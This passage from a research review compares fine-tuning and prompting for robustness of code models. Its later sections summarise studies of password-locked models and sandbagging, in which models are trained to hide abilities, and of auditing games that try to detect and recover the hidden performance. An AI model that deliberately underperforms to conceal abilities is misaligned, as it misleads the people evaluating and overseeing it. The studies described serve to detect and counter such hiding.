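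The fine-tuning method may matter too. All four configurations that used LoRA did better on altered problems after training on altered data, while the two that used full fine-tuning did worse. The fully tuned models were also the two smallest, so the effects of method and size are impossible to separate here. There is some outside evidence for an effect of method, since full fine-tuning of StarCoder-3B on similar data by He and colleagues raised its score on the original problems by 9.5 points, compared with 5.1 with LoRA in the newer study.

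Liu and colleagues tested whether training on altered data helped, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within pairs tend to go in one direction. RD was significantly better after training on character, word or mixed alterations than after clean fine-tuning, but not after training on sentence-level ones (p = 0.46). Each of these tests used 24 pairs from only six configurations, two of which used the same model, so the pairs aren't independent and the p-values are probably too small. On the most realistic test set, which has alterations from all levels, there were six pairs, and none of the four kinds of training had a significant effect (p between 0.09 and 0.56).

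### The share and amount of altered data

The experiment on the share of altered data starts from the clean fine-tuned models, so 0% altered data means an average RD of 0.13, not 0.78. The aim is to get the small remaining improvement with the smallest trade-off.

Liu and colleagues found the best balance when 50% to 70% of the training items were altered. With less than 30%, the models gained little. With 90% or more, RD often improved further but the scores on the original problems suffered. Across the whole range, those scores fell by less than five points. The largest improvement in RD was about 0.20, for the 32-bit CodeLlama at 70%. (The paper gives this figure both as percentage points and as a relative reduction. Points seem more likely, since this configuration went from 0.28 with clean data to 0.11 with fully altered data.)

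RD didn't fall steadily as the share of altered training data rose. It went up and down depending on which items the random draw had altered, and CodeGen's RD hardly changed beyond 50%. A share of 50% to 70% is a sensible starting point for training a similar model, but three draws per share are too few to establish it as a general optimum. The draws also differ in the kinds of alteration they contain, and some kinds help more than others.

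Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of data from a quarter to three times the original number of items, keeping the share of altered data at 60%. Doubling the data to about 60,000 items cut RD by 25% to 35% on average in four of the six configurations, with little change in scores on the original problems. These are relative reductions, so an RD of 0.12 would fall to between about 0.08 and 0.09. Tripling the data usually brought no further benefit and sometimes lowered the scores, although CodeGen continued to improve. With a quarter or half of the data, RD was 20% to 40% higher and scores on the original problems were 15% to 25% lower.

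Liu and colleagues suggest that very large sets dilute the informative alterations. Another explanation is that the same problems were repeated too often. The original set has only 30,087 problems, so the double and triple sets must contain the same problems several times in different wordings. Most of the models were trained on their data twice, so a typical solution in the triple set would have appeared about six times during training. CodeLlama was trained on its data five times, which raises the figure to about 15. This repetition could encourage memorisation. It also means that the larger sets added wordings and training steps, but no new programming problems.

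### Transfer between kinds of alteration

If fine-tuning teaches a model to tolerate messy descriptions in general, training on one kind of alteration should help with the others. The paper gives the most detail for StarCoderBase-1B. Each column below is a version of the model trained on different data, and each row is a test set. The entries are pass@1 in per cent, with the RD in brackets.

| Test problems | Clean | Character | Word | Sentence | All levels |
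|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character changes | 14.3 (0.33) | 15.6 (0.13) | 14.5 (0.15) | 15.2 (0.27) | 16.6 (0.18) |
| Word changes | 18.4 (0.14) | 15.2 (0.15) | 16.5 (0.04) | 17.6 (0.15) | 18.5 (0.08) |
| Sentence changes | 18.9 (0.11) | 16.6 (0.07) | 16.8 (0.02) | 20.0 (0.03) | 19.2 (0.05) |
| All levels | 17.9 (0.16) | 14.5 (0.19) | 15.0 (0.12) | 17.5 (0.15) | 17.7 (0.12) |

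RD overstates how well training on word changes transfers. The word-trained version has the lowest RD on three of the four altered test sets, including the one with sentence changes, but it solves fewer problems than the clean version on those same three sets. Its RD is low because its score on the original problems dropped from 21.3% to 17.1%.

The scores themselves show a narrower benefit. The model fine-tuned on clean data scored lowest on character changes. Training on any kind of altered data raised that score, and mixing alterations from all levels raised it most, by 2.3 points. On the other tests, altered data rarely beat clean data by more than about a point and often did worse. Mixing all levels was the safest choice because that model ranked first or second on every altered test.

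The same thing happens when the model trains on a single alteration method. When StarCoderBase-1B trained on typing errors, its RD on descriptions with typing errors fell from 0.18 to 0.09, but its score on them also fell, from 17.5% to 16.8%. Training on random capitals transferred best to the other character changes, scoring 17.3% on typing errors and 18.1% on swapped letters. The version trained on clean data still did slightly better on both, at 17.5% and 18.7%. The capitals-trained version did better only on descriptions with random capitals, at 16.3% against 14.8%.

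These results make RD alone a poor training target, because a developer could lower it just by making a model worse at the original problems. A robustness study should therefore report the scores on original and altered problems beside every RD.

### Why clean fine-tuning did almost nothing in 2023

Mouselinos and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning left CodeParrot's scores on altered problems almost unchanged, which seems to contradict the newer result. The two experiments differ in several ways:

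| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | MBPP, at most 974 problems | 30,087 instructions |
| Untuned pass@1 on HumanEval | 4.1% (largest CodeParrot) | 14.3% to 49.4% |
| Alterations | Missing names, keywords and examples | Typing errors, synonyms and rephrasing |
| Main measure of the training effect | pass@100 | pass@1 |

The 2026 training set was at least 30 times larger, and Liu and colleagues got worse results when they cut their training set to a quarter of its size, which still left over 7,000 items. The models were also stronger. Better elicitation can only bring out skill that a model already has, and CodeParrot had little.

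The kind of alteration probably matters too. Ordinary training examples nearly always have informative function names, so they give a model little practice at working without them. Liu and colleagues didn't alter function names, so their finding doesn't show that clean fine-tuning helps when cues like these are missing.

The 2023 study also measured the effect of training mainly at pass@100, which can hide a change in first-attempt success.

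However, the 2023 and 2026 results may not contradict each other much. Untuned CodeParrot had an RD of 0.49 at pass@1 under the most severe alteration and 0.20 or less under the others, whereas the untuned models in 2026 ranged from 0.59 to 0.89. If a format problem caused most of the 2026 losses, clean fine-tuning had a large artificial deficit to remove that was absent in 2023. Fine-tuning CodeParrot on the larger data set, and testing StarCoderBase with missing names and keywords, would show which of these differences matters.

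### Other ways to train for robustness

*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained CodeGen models on a wider range of alterations, including changes to the code in a prompt. The models' average robust pass rate rose from 14.79% to 21.74%. When the test altered code syntax, the share of their score that the models lost fell from 95.02% to 54.95%. This improvement was much larger than the 2026 improvement from training on altered descriptions rather than clean data.

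If software inserts typing errors or useless statements into code that a model is learning to predict, the model may learn to write them itself, as *CodeFort* warns. Altering instructions mostly avoids this risk. In the procedure of He and colleagues, the loss covers only the answer, so the model is not trained to reproduce garbled instructions.

For this reason, the *CodeFort* training does more than add altered copies to the data. One of its methods, adversarial logits pairing, trains the model to give similar next-token scores for the original and altered versions of a program. This is harder when an alteration inserts text, because the software must then match the corresponding tokens in the two versions. Another method, contrastive learning, makes the model's internal representations of the two versions more similar and those of different programs less similar.

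*ReCode* gives some context for the starting figure of 95%. In its tests, CodeGen-2B-mono, a version with extra Python training, lost 94% of its MBPP score when it had to handle every kind of syntax change. Inserting dead code, such as a loop that never runs, lowered the score by 90% by itself, and no other syntax change lowered it by more than 21%. The dead code sometimes came right where the model had to continue writing, which could mislead it about what should come next. If the same was true of the *CodeFort* test, much of the improvement may come from learning to ignore dead code. A comparison with CodeGen models trained for equally long on unaltered code would help show whether the new training methods caused the gain, because training on unaltered code alone made a large difference in the 2026 study.

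### The missing prompts and closed models

Liu and colleagues didn't test few-shot prompts, which would have helped explain the untuned scores. If three clean solved examples had raised untuned StarCoderBase-3B from 3.1% to 20% on altered problems, prompting would have produced most of the gain from fine-tuning, at least for that model. If the score had stayed near 3%, fine-tuning would have supplied something that those examples couldn't.

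They also tested no closed model, and adding one would take more care than giving every model the same prompt. Companies usually train closed models to follow instructions before release, so the nearest match in this study is a StarCoderBase or CodeLlama with clean fine-tuning. If researchers sent identical prompts to a closed model and to untuned CodeLlama, they could find RDs as far apart as 0.17 and 0.89, the difference that clean fine-tuning made to the 16-bit CodeLlama alone.

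## Experiments that use both methods on the same model

Liu and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data but didn't test few-shot prompting. Other researchers have both prompted and fine-tuned the same model, so differences between models can't explain the differences in its scores. Most of them used language tasks and a few used code, but none tested altered programming problems.

### Matched comparisons on sentence pairs

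Mosbach and colleagues used the OPT family, seven models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, all trained on the same text. In the main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The 16 examples came from one of two standard collections, RTE or MNLI. The researchers then tested each model on other pairs from the same collection and on HANS, a challenge set that detects models that answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. This shortcut fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which contain the same words although neither follows from the other.

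The table shows the fine-tuned model's score on HANS minus the prompted model's, in percentage points, averaged over ten draws of examples. A negative number means prompting did better.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights | 350 million weights | −9 | −7 |
| 350 million | 350 million | 1 | 0 |
| 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
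| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The first row compares models of different sizes, the same mismatch that made earlier studies misleading. That row alone would suggest that prompting generalises better, but when the models were the same size, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting or clearly better. Even these comparisons aren't perfectly matched, because the two methods used different wording around the sentences.

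The differences for small models are near zero, but two methods can look equally robust when both fail. The smallest fine-tuned models did poorly on HANS, and most models prompted with MNLI examples scored close to what they would have got by always giving the more common answer.

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting for the 30-billion-weight model, but the last row of the table shows no such lead. The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, probably explains the discrepancy. The table uses the checkpoint that scored best on ordinary sentence pairs, while the paper's main plots use the one that scored best on HANS. Choosing by HANS scores made even some smaller fine-tuned models look good, and 50 HANS examples were enough to find a good checkpoint. A robustness study that used altered test problems to choose a checkpoint would therefore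 give fine-tuning an advantage over a fixed prompt.

Results also varied a lot depending on which examples were drawn. With MNLI examples in its prompt, the largest model did well on HANS in only four of ten runs. On a second task, deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer. With only one prompt and one fine-tuning run, either method could easily have come out ahead.

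Fine-tuning on up to 128 examples helped the larger models on HANS, but the smallest ones improved only on ordinary pairs. LoRA gave results very similar to full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also did better in a check with Pythia, another family of models, with a lead of 0 to 8 points on HANS at equal sizes.

Mosbach and colleagues left out GPT-3, even though OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, because they couldn't tell which fine-tuning method the service used. A matched comparison with a closed model therefore requires knowing the fine-tuning method as well as having access to the service.

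### Artificial languages

MNLI has been public for years, so some models may have trained on it. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow fixed rules. In one of them, a rule turns a placeholder into either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and other rules combine these pieces into long strings of digits. They gave 18 open-weight models the same strings by both methods, with no instructions, and picked the best number of training passes or prompt repetitions for each model.

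The next test was whether a model gave new, correct strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With prompts of at most 32 strings, the average score for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. These scores come from different amounts of data, but fine-tuning also scored higher for most models when both methods used the same number of strings. For three models, including Mistral-7B, prompting came close to fine-tuning.

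Ghosh and colleagues tested both methods after changing between one and five of the language's rules. The methods did about equally well, and both coped only with the smallest change. On MNLI, they found that fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had. Which method does better therefore depends on the test. Ghosh and colleagues also point to flaws in earlier studies. Some that favoured fine-tuning had used models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples, while some that favoured prompting had trained for only a single pass over the data.

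Models that were nearly equal after fine-tuning performed very differently with examples in the prompt. This is the more important result for comparing models, because a gap under few-shot prompting may partly reflect how well each model learns from a prompt, which is not the skill the researcher wants to measure.

### Facts, reversals and inferences

In-context learning is a model's use of material in its prompt. Few-shot prompting is one form of it, but the prompt can also contain facts or documents. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash new facts by fine-tuning it on them or by putting them in its prompt. Gemini is closed to outsiders, but most of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind and could train it.

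| Data set | What the model received | What the test asked |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 descriptions, many with the name always first | Which name fits a description |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten versions | Whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | How troff and yomp are related |
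| Invented hierarchy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories, with nonsense words for the real ones | Rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms, and inferences about categories that the articles barely mention |

The difference was clearest on the celebrity descriptions. With all the descriptions in its prompt, the model got nearly every reversed question right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, worse than guessing, because it always chose a name that had appeared as an answer during training. In-context learning also did much better than fine-tuning on the syllogisms, but its advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons and the invented hierarchy.

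For the largest data sets, Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because very long prompts confused the model. Fine-tuning therefore had more data, so the difference in data can't explain why prompting did better.

There were several exceptions:

- On the invented hierarchy, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, probably because related facts offered another route to the answer. A model that has read that eagles have wings has some reason to connect eagles with birds, even if it never saw that link in the right direction.
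- Neither method did well on the categories that the articles barely mentioned.
- For a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.
- Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made in-context learning much less accurate.

Another test was closer to programming. The model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, such as changing 35ˣ to x³⁵ and "sin" to "meep". Prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding more examples barely changed the results of prompting, but fine-tuning kept improving. Fine-tuning was run only three times for each number of examples, so this evidence is preliminary.

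Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve the fine-tuning data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also prompted it with the whole training set, followed by one document, and asked for all the conclusions it could draw by connecting that document with the others. Finally, they fine-tuned on the original data and the new text together.

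Adding this text to the training data closed most of the gap, and in many tests the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one. The text stated conclusions that had previously been implicit, so the model could learn them directly, but it contained no new facts about the invented world. The researchers did the extra computation once, during training, instead of sending a long prompt with every question.

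The method was less reliable for the mathematical procedure. With eight training examples, adding program-written notes that identified the types of function in each expression helped, but similar notes from a language model didn't help as much.

### Why the results need not conflict

Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised as well as prompting or better, while Lampinen and colleagues usually found the opposite. But they were asking different things of their models:

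| | Mosbach and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Sentence pairs with answers | Facts, mostly in sentences or short articles |
| Amount in the main tests | 16 examples | 69 to 3,600 items |
| What the test required | The same judgement when a shortcut fails | New conclusions from the facts |
| Main models | OPT, up to 30 billion weights | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

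In the HANS test, both sentences are in the prompt with either method. The model only has to learn how to judge them, and either method can teach that. In the celebrity test, a prompted model has the relevant description in its prompt and can use it in either direction. A fine-tuned model has to recall the description, and the loss rewarded it only for producing the description from the name, not the reverse.

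Lampinen and colleagues note that earlier comparisons used ordinary input-output tasks and that theirs went beyond these. The models also differ, so the tasks may not explain the whole disagreement. Running the reversal tests on OPT, or HANS on Gemini, would help separate the two explanations.

Which method generalises better therefore depends on whether the test needs a skill or a stored fact, how far the test differs from the examples, and how many examples there are.

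### Inferring programs from examples

Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, tested models on a harder kind of coding problem, in which the model is given only inputs and outputs and has to work out the program. For example, if `4,2,8` becomes `2,0,6` and `9,9,9,9` becomes `0,0,0,0`, the model should write a function that subtracts the smallest number from every element. The other tasks were editing text and writing programs that draw a given picture.

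Li and Ellis started with 40 to 200 problems per task. They had a language model write thousands of similar programs and inputs, then ran the programs to get the correct outputs. They fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder models on this larger set with LoRA. Untuned models did poorly, but the fine-tuned 33-billion-parameter model solved 82% of the text-editing problems and 90% of the drawing problems. On list problems, it did better than GPT-4 and the best earlier search programs.

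The model rarely found a correct program on the first attempt. The researchers generated tens or hundreds of programs per problem and discarded those that didn't fit the given examples. If they had scored only first attempts, they would have found little ability in the model.

The gains also depended on the training problems. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 76% on text editing when its training data was derived from problems in the same collection as the test. It scored 59% when the data came from a different, easier collection. The 17-point drop reflects both the unfamiliar problem type and the easier training, so we can't attribute all of it to either one.

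After training a model on clean computer drawings, Li and Ellis gave it rough hand drawings. Most of its programs no longer matched the picture, although a few of the 64 attempts were reasonable. This test resembles a perturbation such as adding typing errors to a problem description, because both make the input messier while leaving the correct program essentially the same.

Li and Ellis could partly fix such failures if they had more problems like those in the test, even without solutions. The model tried the new problems, and Li and Ellis used the programs that produced the right outputs as the starting point for more training data. Scores rose by around ten points or more on every task, but the model still could not solve problems very unlike those it could solve before.

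Li and Ellis's results are strong evidence that fine-tuning can bring out or build an ability that a plain prompt doesn't reveal. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning beats few-shot prompting, because the prompts for lists and text were zero-shot and contained only the problem's own input-output pairs.

### Prompting and LoRA on the same code models

Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods more directly on ordinary coding requests in *Exploring Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Techniques for Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023). They used CoNaLa, which consists mostly of one-line solutions from a programmers' question site, and CodeAlpacaPy, which has longer programs. The table shows how often one of ten programs from CodeLlama-7B matched the reference solution exactly.

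| Elicitation | CoNaLa | CodeAlpacaPy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| Few-shot prompt, random examples | 29.8% | 11.6% |
| Few-shot prompt, similar examples | 35.2% | Lower than with random examples |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.3% | 16.2% |

On CoNaLa, prompting with random examples achieved 70% of the gain from fine-tuning, and prompting with similar examples achieved 87%. On CodeAlpacaPy, random examples achieved only half of the gain. A study that compared fine-tuning only with a zero-shot prompt would have greatly exaggerated the advantage of fine-tuning on CoNaLa.

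The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data, because a prompt held at most 16 examples and each fine-tuning set had more than 2,000. Adding examples to the prompt wouldn't easily fix this, because most models did best with about eight on CoNaLa and three or four on CodeAlpacaPy, and got worse with more.

The score requires an exact match, so examples in the prompt and fine-tuning may both raise it by teaching the model how the reference solutions usually look. Fine-tuning's advantage was less consistent on a measure that gives credit for close resemblance.

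Weyssow and colleagues ran programs against tests on APPS, the set of contest-style problems from the Codex study. LoRA raised the pass@1 of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct from 4.2% to 5.6% on introductory problems and from 0.8% to 1.0% on interview problems, but lowered it from 0.6% to 0.3% on competition problems. These changes are small compared with the fivefold rise on CoNaLa, although the APPS problems are much harder. The researchers had no few-shot results for APPS because the longer prompts didn't fit in their GPU's memory, so the part of the study that measured working programs can't show which method is better.

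Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen (2026) found a similar result in *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation*. They adapted StarCoder and DeepSeekCoder to general Python, machine learning and image processing, taking both the prompt examples and the fine-tuning data from about 20,000 exercises per area written by GPT-4o. Examples in the prompt made the programs look more suited to the area but had limited effect on benchmark accuracy. LoRA fine-tuning did better on both suitability and accuracy for most tasks. The suitability measure favours LoRA somewhat, since it compares programs with GPT-4o's solutions and the fine-tuned models had trained on thousands of them.

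Giagnorio and colleagues found that five solved examples reduced syntax errors in the new languages Gleam and MoonBit by about 15%, while extracts from the language's documentation reduced them by 9%. The examples apparently taught the models more about syntax than the extracts did.

Researchers can also combine the methods by fine-tuning a model on prompts that contain examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this on tasks including translation and turning questions into database queries. When the training prompts contained random examples, the model later gained little from examples closely related to the question. When they contained only similar examples, the model did worse on questions without a close match and was more likely to copy answers from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems. So even a study that combines the methods for every model has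 to report how it chose the examples.

### What carries over to altered programming problems

The evidence that both methods can generalise well comes from experiments on sentence pairs, artificial languages and invented facts. Fine-tuning mostly does better in the coding studies, but those studies measure performance on new problems, not on damaged versions of familiar ones. Any claim about which method gives a lower RD on the same code model is therefore an inference.

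Altered programming problems seem closer to HANS than to the celebrity questions. The prompt contains the whole description, and the model has to do a familiar task despite misleading or messy wording, not recall a fact from its training data. This suggests that fine-tuning has no built-in disadvantage on such problems, which is consistent with the large gain from clean fine-tuning in the 2026 robustness study. Reversal failures would be a greater concern if a model had to learn an unfamiliar programming library from its documentation and then use it in new ways.

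How much the test differs from the training data probably matters too. Li and Ellis's results suggest that fine-tuning on altered problems should help most with the kinds of alteration in the training set. For other kinds, the results with artificial languages give some reason to expect a smaller difference between fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, but changing a grammar rule is very different from misspelling a word.

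Ghosh and colleagues also changed a language's symbols while keeping its rules the same. Prompting was more sensitive to this change than fine-tuning, and did worst with tokens that are rare in training data. Typing errors often split a word into unusual tokens, so examples full of errors may be hard to learn from in a prompt. The comparison is loose, though, because the models had to learn the artificial languages from scratch, whereas they have already learned most of the words that typing errors damage.

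Lampinen and colleagues' method of adding text to the training data resembles perturbation-aware fine-tuning, because both show the model the same content in several forms. Lampinen's method improved answers even to rephrased questions about facts in the original data. But its most distinctive gains were on questions that required the model to draw new conclusions, which a programming problem with a typo doesn't require.

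These experiments don't give researchers a standard correction for a study that prompts a closed model and fine-tunes an open one. The difference between fine-tuning and prompting measured on the open model may not apply to the closed one, since it varied widely even between two OPT models trained on the same text. With RTE examples, fine-tuning beat prompting by 11 points on HANS for the 13-billion-weight model but trailed by 2 points for the 30-billion-weight one, so a correction from one would have been wrong by 13 points for the other.

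## Tests on models whose hidden ability is known

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had, or it may have taught a new one. With an ordinary model, researchers can't tell which happened from the scores alone, because they rise in both cases. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They knew what each model could do, so they could measure how much of that ability an elicitation method recovered.

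### Revealing an ability and teaching one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask what a model can produce within a realistic budget, such as a fixed number of attempts. Asking whether it could ever write a certain program is not very useful, because a language model gives almost any program some tiny probability. Training reveals an ability when it makes outputs already within that budget more frequent, and creates one when it brings new outputs within the budget. The training method doesn't determine which of these happens. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can teach a model something new, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, may only make rare successes more common.

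This suggests checking the untrained model with repeated sampling, as in the comparison of Codex with Codex-S. But the result depends on the number of samples, since a model that needs 10,000 attempts to succeed would seem to lack the skill if it were sampled only 100 times.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model had to learn from the training data. They record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, then subtract the final model's average loss on new examples:

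EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Excess description length (EDL) is measured in bits. Suppose a model's loss is 10 bits per answer before training and 2 bits at the end. If the first example alone brings the loss down to 2, the EDL is 8 bits, however many examples follow. If the loss falls evenly over 1,000 examples, the excess over the final loss averages 4 bits per example and the EDL is about 4,000 bits. A small EDL combined with a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability.

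One example can be enough when a model only has to work out which of its abilities to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single solved question shows it which kind of answer the researcher wants.

*Bits That Count* reports that revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. To check that prior knowledge caused the difference, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill, such as multiplication, and then trained them on a task that needed it. Teaching the skill first cut the information required for the task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

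The number of weights that must change is a similar clue. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between models before fine-tuning and fully fine-tuned models. At 32 bits each, 100 weights hold 400 bytes, which leaves little room for a new skill.

Neither measure has an established threshold for code, and learning an answer format also takes very little information. If a model learns from one example that its program must print the result instead of returning it, its score could jump without any change in programming skill.

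### Hiding an ability behind a password

To make a password-locked model, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a strong model to give a much weaker model's answers to prompts without the password and good answers to prompts with it. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model wouldn't unlock in response to any odd sentence.

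The finished model has a low score without the password and a high one with it. The researcher then tries to raise the low score without using the password, and can calculate

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If the model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 42% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. The score with the password proves that the model has at least that much ability, so it is a natural target for elicitation. The score after elicitation can exceed it, because training can also improve the model in ways unrelated to the lock.

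The researchers were mainly concerned with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure, which isn't strategic. Most low coding scores are presumably ordinary failures, so the results on locked models apply to them only by analogy.

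### How little training recovered the ability

Greenblatt and colleagues used four realistic tasks and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. These are the results on the realistic tasks after fine-tuning on good demonstrations, meaning problems with high-quality answers:

| Task | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the ability | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
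| Mathematics problems | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining mistakes in code | Often one | Well below the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | A few hundred | Close to the score with the password |

The multiple-choice task probably needed more because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model little information and is easy to memorise. A worked solution has hundreds of tokens, all of which show what a good answer looks like.

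When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but below their own scores with the password, however many demonstrations they trained on. For explanations of coding mistakes, even the good demonstrations didn't fully restore performance, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate them well. A low score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that an ability is missing.

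Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the other areas. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one generally unlocked the other.

Simple reinforcement learning often worked without good demonstrations, as long as the researchers could tell which answers were correct. In one method, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. The model needed to get some answers right early on. The method did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model had learned to imitate a very weak model and so gave few correct answers to reward.

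### The results on code

For the coding task, the hidden ability was that of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, and the visible answers imitated Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. Greenblatt and colleagues combined 3,837 problems from APPS and MBPP and converted them to C++ programs that read an input and print an output. They counted a problem as solved if the model's most likely program gave the right outputs.

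Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations raised the locked model's score close to its score with the password. Reinforcement learning also recovered most of the hidden performance. When the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail reward with GPT-3.5's rating of each program, the model improved faster at first. Its performance later declined because the highest-rated programs weren't always correct.

Two features of the set-up made recovery easier than it might be for an ordinary code model. The researchers removed the hardest APPS problems and any that GPT-4 couldn't solve. They also trained a strong model on GPT-4's solutions, trained the locked model to give the strong model's answers after the password, and then used GPT-4's solutions again as demonstrations for unlocking it. A single demonstration therefore closely resembled programs the locked model had already learned to write. The result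 is good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out a well-practised skill, but weaker evidence that one solved problem would bring out a skill the model has rarely used.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) didn't compare few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on code. On MMLU, they found that few-shot prompting sometimes failed to restore full performance, while fine-tuning usually restored it. But they had trained the MMLU model with a solved question in every prompt, so it had practised giving weak answers after a correct example. That makes the test unusually hard for few-shot prompting. In other respects the test may have been easy for prompting, because the researchers made no special effort to make the locks resist it. They consider their models poorly suited to evaluating prompting methods.

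*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on locked models, using multiple-choice questions and code generation. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both methods could recover hidden ability on the multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on code.

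This is the most relevant result for studies that prompt a closed code model and fine-tune an open one, because it suggests that the prompted model's score could miss ability that training would bring out. Le and colleagues report the ranking but not the size of the gap, so readers can't use it to estimate how much a prompt-only study would miss. The results may differ between the tasks because a multiple-choice answer takes only one good token, while a program can fail if the model returns to its weak behaviour at any point.

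In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also found prompting unreliable, on larger models. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were hiding ability. The tests included BigCodeBench as well as reasoning, science and computer-security tasks. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were 70-billion-weight Llama models locked to imitate an 8-billion-weight Llama unless given the password.

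The testers tried few-shot prompts and sixteen other instructions. Cedar, which was hiding ability on many tasks, gained less from them than the small Llama model, which was hiding nothing. Oak hid ability only on the security tasks, where prompting raised its score by 8 percentage points and the password raised it by 13. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task recovered all the hidden performance in both Cedar and Oak.

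### When training adds more than the lock had hidden

Single-demonstration training always raised Cedar's score above its score with the password, and it raised Oak's score on the security tasks by about 35 points. The lock had hidden only 13 of those points, so about 22 came from something else. Without the password, a researcher could not have separated these two parts of the gain and might have estimated Oak's hidden ability at almost three times its actual size.

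Some of the excess may have arisen because the testers trained on the same demonstration many times and kept the version that gained most on the test, which favours lucky results. The Llama model may also have been performing below its ability before anyone locked it.

Models with nothing hidden also improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training on a single demonstration. The small Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, and gained just as much when the demonstration was a BigCodeBench solution. One coding example is unlikely to have taught it general reasoning, so the training probably improved something useful across tasks, such as how it laid out its answers.

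A single demonstration can also teach a model something new. In noughts and crosses, training on one game brought most of the models to nearly 100%. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the game it had seen. For Cedar, this training produced no significant improvement on any other task. A large gain from one example therefore does not prove that a model already had the skill.

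It is just as easy to mistake a real lack of skill for a hidden ability. One of the five models, Yew, was the small Llama model with extra layers that only made it look larger. After 160 hours of work, the testers put the chance that Yew was hiding ability at 95%, partly because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. The rules rewarded confident answers, so they may have overstated the probability. When they could also fine-tune the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly, although they ran out of time to train Yew.

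### From installed locks to ordinary failures

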